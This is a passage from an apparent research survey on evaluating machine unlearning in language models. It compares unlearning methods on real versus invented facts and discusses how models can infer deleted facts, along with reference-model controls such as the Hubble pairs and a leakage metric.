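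| Method | Real facts, forgotten | Real facts, kept | Contracts, forgotten | Contracts, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Results on invented contracts are a poor guide to choosing a method for real facts. Gradient ascent looks reasonable on the contracts but destroys the model on real facts. Of the five methods, AlphaEdit is the best at separating forgotten from kept facts when the facts are real, and the worst on the contracts.

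However, the two halves of the table differ in more than the origin of the facts. The model had to forget 40 of 217 real facts (18%) but only 20 of 400 contract questions (5%), and the two sets have different kinds of questions and answers. The pattern also does not hold on Mistral 7B, where DPO wiped out nearly everything on the contracts.

Some methods may work on both kinds of knowledge. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that its method removed both TOFU's invented authors and pretrained knowledge. The comparisons suggest that fine-tuned facts are often easier to unlearn, but only Chew and colleagues matched the two kinds at all closely, and they did so for pictures.

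### The faults of real facts

Tests on real people avoid these problems but have others. Databases of real facts are incomplete, so a test can miss a path to the target. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so a tester cannot know how often a fact appeared in it. Testers therefore usually choose people about whom the model already answers questions well. *PULSE* (2025) does this with celebrities, and RWKU also covers famous people.

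That choice makes the sample unlike the people who are likely to ask to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues doubt that it makes sense for a model to forget a former president or a pop star. They expect requests to come from private individuals who appear in very few documents, and they designed the invented authors to resemble them. Fame probably makes unlearning harder. Iofinova and Alistarh cite earlier work by Krishnan and colleagues, who found that facts that appeared more often in training were harder to remove and that removing them did more damage. A method that fails on Stephen King might therefore work on somebody with a single Wikipedia article, and a test that uses only celebrities would not show this.

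Guessing affects both kinds of test. A model can guess a real person's nationality from the name alone, and datasets of invented people tend to include the same clues to be realistic. Names in the Hubble biographies fit the person's nationality, and TOFU's names depend on the place and year of birth. PISTOL uses random letters as names, which removes the clues but makes its questions unlike anything a user would ask.

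### What a model can infer without being taught

A deeper problem with counting right answers is that a model may be able to infer a fact it no longer remembers. Suppose a model has been made to forget where Mary lives but still knows that she works at Acme and that Acme is in Springfield. It may answer "Springfield" because it retains some trace of the old fact, or because it inferred the answer from her workplace, as a model that had never read where she lives might also do. A right answer therefore proves leftover knowledge only if a model that was never taught the fact would have got it wrong.

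*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. An embedding represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers and uses these lists to rank possible triples. The researchers deleted some facts, then continued to train the embedding on other true facts, as its owner would when the graph grows. The deleted facts came back, although the new training did not include them.

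But some of them also came back in an embedding that the researchers had trained from scratch without those facts, because the rest of the graph helps to predict them. Fazel and colleagues therefore subtract that part:

leakage = rise in the unlearned model's score on the deleted facts − rise in the never-taught model's score

Recovery in the never-taught embedding accounts for some of the recovery after deletion, but still leaves a clear failure. In one experiment, an embedding treated with GraphDPO, a recent method, ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the never-taught embedding did, so it would have passed a test on the day of release. After the further training, it had regained about as much as GraphDPO had removed, beyond what the never-taught embedding recovered.

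Embeddings are designed to predict missing links, so they probably infer more than a language model would. Fazel and colleagues cite a study in which a language model retrained without TOFU's forgotten authors regained nothing during ordinary fine-tuning. This is to be expected, since those authors have no connections and nothing else in the data points to them.

The objection does little to weaken a test that uses invented facts taught separately and requires the model to answer immediately, because models then fail to combine two such facts even when they know both. A right answer on such a test is more likely to come from memory or a lucky guess. The objection is much stronger if the model can write out its reasoning or if a question combines an invented fact with a real one.

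For real facts, a reference model is usually impractical because it would require repeating the pretraining without those facts. The tests on real people in earlier sections instead compare a model with itself before unlearning, which corrects for facts it never knew but not for facts it can infer. For example, Shah and colleagues found that models kept 40% of their accuracy on three-hop questions, but without a model that had never read about those celebrities, they could not show how much of the 40% was inference or guesswork.

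The Hubble models come closest to filling this gap. Wei, Godbole and colleagues released models of up to 8 billion parameters in pairs, one trained with the added biographies and one without. They randomly assigned each biography to appear from 0 to 256 times in training. The people whose biographies appeared zero times serve as a control group within the same model. If the model gives the correct nationality as often for them as for the people it was meant to forget, the unlearning has worked on that detail. The people are still invented, but their biographies were mixed in with ordinary web pages during pretraining.

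No test yet combines a reference model of this kind with questions drawn from a richly connected graph. TOFU has the reference model, but its invented authors are not connected to one another and most of its questions are direct. EDU-RELAT has the connections and the rules, and adding a reference model would take only one more round of fine-tuning. A tester could teach a model the whole family tree except for the fact that Camila is Wyatt's mother, and then ask who his mother is. If that model names Camila as often as the unlearned one does, the answer comes from the facts about Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, and further training against the target fact would achieve nothing.
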